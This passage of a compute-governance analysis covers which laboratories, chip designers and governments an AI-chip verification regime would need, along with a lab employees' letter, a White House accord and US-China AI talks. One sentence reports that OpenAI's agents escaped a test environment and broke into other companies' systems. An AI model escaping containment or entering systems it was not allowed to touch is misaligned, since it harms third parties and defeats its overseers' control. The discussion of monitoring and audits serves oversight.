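| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google TPUs |
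| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |

The central estimates for the laboratories add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 31% of the roughly 20 million that companies had bought by the end of 2025. But chips take time to install, so fewer were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The laboratories' share would then be 38% or 51%.

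A rule that applied only to these five laboratories would therefore not cover between half and two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Most of that computing power is used for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Its users would benefit from being exempt, but the same chips could support dozens of large training runs, so the rule would also have to cover any new developer that assembled enough of them.

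Epoch AI's figures also leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other leading Chinese developers, and they include the computing power that laboratories use to answer customers' questions. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between answering those questions and research in 2025, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments instead of final training runs. Inspectors would have to monitor all of a laboratory's chips to find the ones doing frontier training.

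The laboratories' share of computing power is likely to grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If that happened, a rule for a handful of developers would cover most of the chips in use.

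### Removing one company at a time

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a chip's designer, its owner and the AI developer using it are usually different companies. The table shows what a requirement on chip designers would fail to cover if one designer stayed out. The last column divides that designer's fourth-quarter output by the 145,000 H100s needed for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

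| Designer missing | New chips lost | Training that could escape | Runs its quarterly output could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66% | OpenAI's, SpaceXAI's, most of Meta's and part of Anthropic's | 20 |
| Google | 22% | Google DeepMind's and part of Anthropic's | 6 |
| AMD | 5% | Perhaps some of Meta's | 1 |
| Amazon | 5% | A large part of Anthropic's | 1 |

The share of new chips that a requirement covers is a poor guide to how much frontier training it covers. Amazon supplies only 5% of new computing power, but at the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at an Amazon campus in Indiana. That was roughly 42% of Anthropic's total and enough for three of the large runs. If Amazon stayed out, a requirement covering the other 95% would miss much of a leading laboratory's training.

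A rule on Nvidia would leave a wider gap at Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs provide almost 4 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents in its computing capacity, so the rule would reach about a fifth of the total. DeepMind could do its frontier training on the TPUs.

AMD might have to take part, although it looks easier to leave out because none of the five laboratories depended on it in 2025. Epoch AI, using estimates from 2024, attributes most of AMD's sales to Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI has since agreed to buy AMD chips on a very large scale, and any developer might do the same if AMD's were the only chips without a mechanism. Switching to a different kind of chip takes months of engineering, though less for Anthropic, which already uses three kinds.

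At least Nvidia, Google and Amazon would therefore have to take part to cover the five laboratories as they were in late 2025. AMD would also have to join, so that nobody could switch to its chips. Laboratories' chip use changes fast. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, Anthropic agreed to rent SpaceXAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A register that listed those chips under SpaceXAI would have been wrong within months, so a register would have to record each change of user as well as each sale.

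### What Washington can compel alone

The four designers, the five laboratories and the five largest owners of AI chips are all American. Congress could require them to register chips, report large training runs and submit to inspection. In principle, American law alone could cover 97% of new chips and all training by the five leading American laboratories. American companies' data centres abroad would be harder to inspect, since officials need the host country's permission to enter.

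The US government has already shown that it can halt an American developer's product. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). The controls applied to finished models, so the case does not set a precedent for checking how a company trains its next one. But the suspension suggests that the main obstacle to domestic rules is a lack of political will, since the companies obey federal orders.

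A scheme limited to the US government and American companies would have to rely on chip designers' own figures, because the factories that could confirm them are mostly in Asia. Other governments would also have to trust the US government's assurance that its companies were complying, and China would have little reason to do so.

### Where allied consent matters

**Taiwan** could fix the first weakness by admitting inspectors to TSMC. The US government could press TSMC for records by threatening to cut off its access to American tools, but it cannot send inspectors into a factory in Tainan without Taiwan's permission. If Taiwan stayed out, the requirement would still apply to the American designers, but there would be no independent check on their totals, and a new foreign designer might escape it.

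**South Korea** could partly make up for Taiwan's absence by sharing the memory sales records of SK Hynix and Samsung. If Taiwan helped but South Korea did not, inspectors could count dies and packages but could not compare those counts with memory sales. Inspectors could catch a large lie by a chip designer with either country's records, but having both would make it much harder for a designer and a single supplier to hide chips together.

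**The Netherlands** matters less for American training than ASML's monopoly suggests. The factories that serve American developers already have their scanners, so a Dutch refusal to take part would not let any of the five laboratories escape the requirements. A refusal would matter later if ASML sold scanners to a company building an advanced factory in a country outside the regime. **Japan** is in a similar position because of its equipment and photoresist makers. Inspectors would also need Japan's consent to visit Micron's factories there.

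In theory, these governments could act without the United States. Taiwan could require an approved mechanism in every accelerator that TSMC makes, which would cover about as many new chips as an American law on chip designers. But TSMC depends on American equipment and customers, and Taiwan depends on American weapons, so Taiwan seems very unlikely to impose such a rule on Nvidia if the American government objected.

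### What only Beijing can deliver

Without China, a regime would miss about 3% of new chips, plus most of the chips that Chinese companies already own. These made up just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is roughly a million H100-equivalents, enough for six or seven training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations each. Only the Chinese government could let inspectors into the data centres that hold them.

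Conditions on the sale of American chips would do little to fill the gap while Chinese companies buy so few, because a licence can bind only the companies that apply for one. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to develop competing chips.

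### Which risks call for full coverage

Covering most frontier training would be enough to reduce some risks greatly. Suppose that developers carry out 40 frontier runs a year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident:

- With no safety requirement: 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% chance of at least one accident
- With 39 of the 40 runs made safe: 1%

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to real accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Rules that covered only American laboratories could make incidents like that much rarer, whatever happened in China.

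The calculation fails if the missing run is far more dangerous than the others. A developer that avoids the rules may also be careless about safety. If its one run carried a 20% risk, the total risk would be at least 20% no matter how careful everyone else was.

Other dangers arise once a model reaches a certain level of ability, whoever builds it. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, one developer releasing it freely would undo the precautions of the rest. Those who believe that a single superintelligent system could end human civilisation also need every sufficiently large training run to be covered. For them, covering 97% of new chips is useful only if the other 3% cannot support such a run, and Huawei's share is already enough for several runs if the limit is set lower.

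Partial coverage would still delay these dangers. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a group with 3% of the leaders' computing power could match the leaders' present models in a little over three years, or sooner if it also acquired more chips. Governments could use that time to prepare defences or to negotiate with countries that had not joined.

American developers may accept a burdensome rule if it binds all their American rivals, but they will resist if they think the delay it causes would let Chinese developers overtake them. Even a regime meant to cover most training, rather than all of it, could therefore lose support because of the training it leaves out.

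### The laboratories' letter

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to Fortune, a slowdown would require a way to verify it and to hold every company to the same rules at once.

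Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to the government. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after his company's agents had broken out that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. Chip records could help by giving each company some evidence about what its rivals were doing.

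The request is modest, though. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. OpenAI's statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says only that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Signatories do not commit to letting inspectors see how a laboratory uses its chips. The companies The Next Web names do not include those that would have to supply the evidence, such as TSMC and SK Hynix.

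### The White House Accord

The companies went a little further on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind SpaceXAI's models, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
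2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees both sets of reports.

The Accord's six signatories include all five laboratories in Epoch AI's estimates and the designers of 87% of new AI computing power. This is close to the group a compute-level guarantee would need. But none of the Accord's four layers deals with chips, and it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. It also does not specify what auditors must test.

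The government has since added deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These are the first dates by which outsiders can judge whether the companies are keeping their promises.

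The external auditors could also use chip records. An auditor who sees only the runs that OpenAI chooses to disclose cannot know whether there were others. If Microsoft and Oracle confirmed how many chip-hours OpenAI had used, the auditor could look for large amounts that the declared work didn't explain. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have not signed the Accord, so they would have to agree separately, or their customers would have to ask them for the records.

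Binding rules remain possible. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the US government was considering making the Accord legally binding. Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due at the start of February 2027. Nvidia's position may shift before then, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November.

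### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about chips. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that export controls were not part of the talks. This rules out, for now, a bargain in which China opens its data centres in return for relief from those controls.

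Less than a week later, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a meeting by November. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) nearly match, but Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Both texts describe the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions inspections or limits on training.

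Even the incident channel needs institutions that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to alert each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

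Building those reporting systems would help prepare for a chip agreement, because officials who receive incident reports could later receive records of large training runs. McGuire, whose forecasts of Huawei's output appear above, is less hopeful. He told a panel that the September results might already be near the limit of what US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

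Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in China in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. An inspection regime for AI chips would need a written treaty and an international body to enforce it, and Trump appears to reject that kind of arrangement.
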